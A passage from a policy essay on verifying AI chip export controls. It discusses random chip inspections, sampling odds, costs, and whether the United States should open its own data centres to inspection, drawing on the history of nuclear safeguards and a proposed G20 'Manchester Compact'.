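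Inspectors would also have to check enough chips at each site to detect missing ones. Suppose a site should have 20,000 chips and 200 are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the inventory and asks to see those chips. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 20 chips are missing, the chance falls to about 26 per cent.

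Innocent discrepancies would be common unless the inventory were up to date. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 advanced GPUs in which staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 20,000 chips would replace about 90 a year. If its inventory were a year old, a sample of 300 would include at least one replaced chip about three times in four. Inspectors would therefore need a way to resolve discrepancies before accusing anyone. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, the IAEA normally begins by asking the state to explain a discrepancy, and it may ask for more information or repeat its measurements.

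Five years of clean inspections would be good evidence against large-scale smuggling from the listed sites. They would not show what was happening at unlisted sites or what anyone had used the chips for. They would also not rule out that an operator had moved chips after a visit or borrowed some from another site before one.

Three visits a year would not equalise the burden either. An American site would be visited about once every 17 years on average, while a newer cloud company in Malaysia would have to run Nvidia's location software all the time. The United States could close most of this gap by keeping the random visits and also requiring every listed site to run the same software continuously. This need not be expensive, since Avellar puts the cost of the server network for timing checks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the software on the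 chips.

### Four possible gains

The most likely gain from a reciprocal offer is evidence that the checks are tolerable. American data centres could provide cost figures for chip checks, as Exxon did for nuclear safeguards. One idea for checks abroad is to choose chips by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to an American embassy or a similar office. If American companies had to send chips to a federal office on the same notice, the government would soon learn how disruptive the checks are.

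Industry resistance could prevent this demonstration. The American semiconductor industry has already objected to tracking requirements on exports, and data-centre operators would have little to gain from accepting checks that now fall mainly on foreign competitors. The government could begin with volunteers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes voluntary commitments by companies among its ideas for pilot programmes. But the volunteers would probably be large, well-run companies, so a small Malaysian operator could reasonably doubt that its costs would be as low.

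Second, the offer would provide a place to test verification methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and Reuel, 2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed specialised hardware. Avellar sees export checks as a way to try out methods that later agreements might need. At a cooperative American site, researchers could also test whether inspectors notice cheating, for example by replacing 50 chips with dummies.

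However, the United States could test these methods without making a reciprocal offer. An offer would add to the testing only if experts from the buyers' countries took part, because they could then judge the methods for themselves. Testing is therefore a weak reason to make an offer, though it would be a useful by-product.

An offer could also answer part of the complaint about unequal treatment. Belfield acknowledges that critics may attack a system of restricted chip exports as they have attacked the NPT, for dividing states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. Putting the same location software on chips in Texas as on chips in Malaysia would remove one visible inequality. It would do less to calm fears of a hidden off switch, because the US government has little reason to turn off chips in Texas. Ansari expects importing states to resist giving chip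 producers the power to disable chips remotely.

A larger inequality would remain, because the United States would still decide who may buy the chips. Even if it opened every data centre in the country to inspectors, it could refuse a licence to a Malaysian company. A reciprocal offer would probably be more persuasive if the United States also committed to deciding quickly on licences for buyers that pass the checks, since delay may be their main problem.

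At its most ambitious, the offer could help prepare for a mutual agreement with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two countries lead a coalition to limit the training of AI models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. Three visits a year would be a very small step by comparison, but they could still give American companies and officials some experience with outside inspectors.

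The history of the nuclear offers gives little reason to expect China to respond in kind. In 1964 the United States opened a power reactor to the IAEA and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union did not, and its own voluntary offer agreement took effect only in 1985. China would also have limited interest in a count of American chips, because it would want to know what the United States was training on them, and a count could not reveal that. Baker and colleagues point out that states would have to rule out hidden data centres as well as check the known ones.

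Espionage is another obstacle. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and Belfield expects fear of Chinese spying to make it harder to include China in an international agency. The United States could use its veto to keep Chinese inspectors out of its data centres. That would protect American companies, but the trial would then not test inspections by Chinese inspectors, which worry those companies most.

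Rivals have accepted much more intrusive inspections when both wanted an agreement. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Practice with inspections at home could save time if the United States and China ever both wanted an agreement, but it is unlikely to make them want one. The case for an offer should therefore not depend on a Chinese response.

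### Exporters with few large data centres

The United States could make the most meaningful offer because it has both the strictest rules for foreign buyers and the largest AI data centres. The offer would place a real burden on American companies, many of which compete with the foreign companies that face American checks.

An offer by the Netherlands would be less burdensome and less informative than an American one. If it listed three data centres, inspectors could visit all of them every year. But a Malaysian cloud company would learn little from this, because the checks it objects to are American and so are its strongest competitors. Dutch export controls mainly concern machines for making chips, so a reciprocal Dutch offer would have to apply the conditions placed on foreign users of those machines to the few users in the Netherlands.

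Taiwan and South Korea could offer to open their chip factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could monitor such factories continuously. This would be a stronger signal because it would put some of the industry's most valuable secrets at risk. However, it would address a different complaint, because factory inspections would not show data-centre operators what checks on their own chips would be like.

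### The Manchester Compact as a possible venue

Britain's plans for its 2027 G20 presidency could provide an occasion for an offer. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Britain has put this agreement ahead of its own AI law.

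Independent safety checks on AI systems are different from checks on where chips are, so a reciprocal offer would have to be added to the Compact. The G20's membership is also an imperfect fit. It includes the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, but not Taiwan. Of the five countries facing the new American licence requirement, Indonesia and Brazil are members, while Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand are not.

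Politics also makes a binding commitment to inspections look unlikely in 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) describes American reservations and a very tight timetable. The United States could still announce its own offer at the summit, because a unilateral promise would not need the other members' agreement.

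Britain could also act alongside the United States, as it did in 1967. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker. But Britain is not a major exporter of AI chips, so an offer covering its own data centres would do more to test the procedures than to answer the buyers' complaint.
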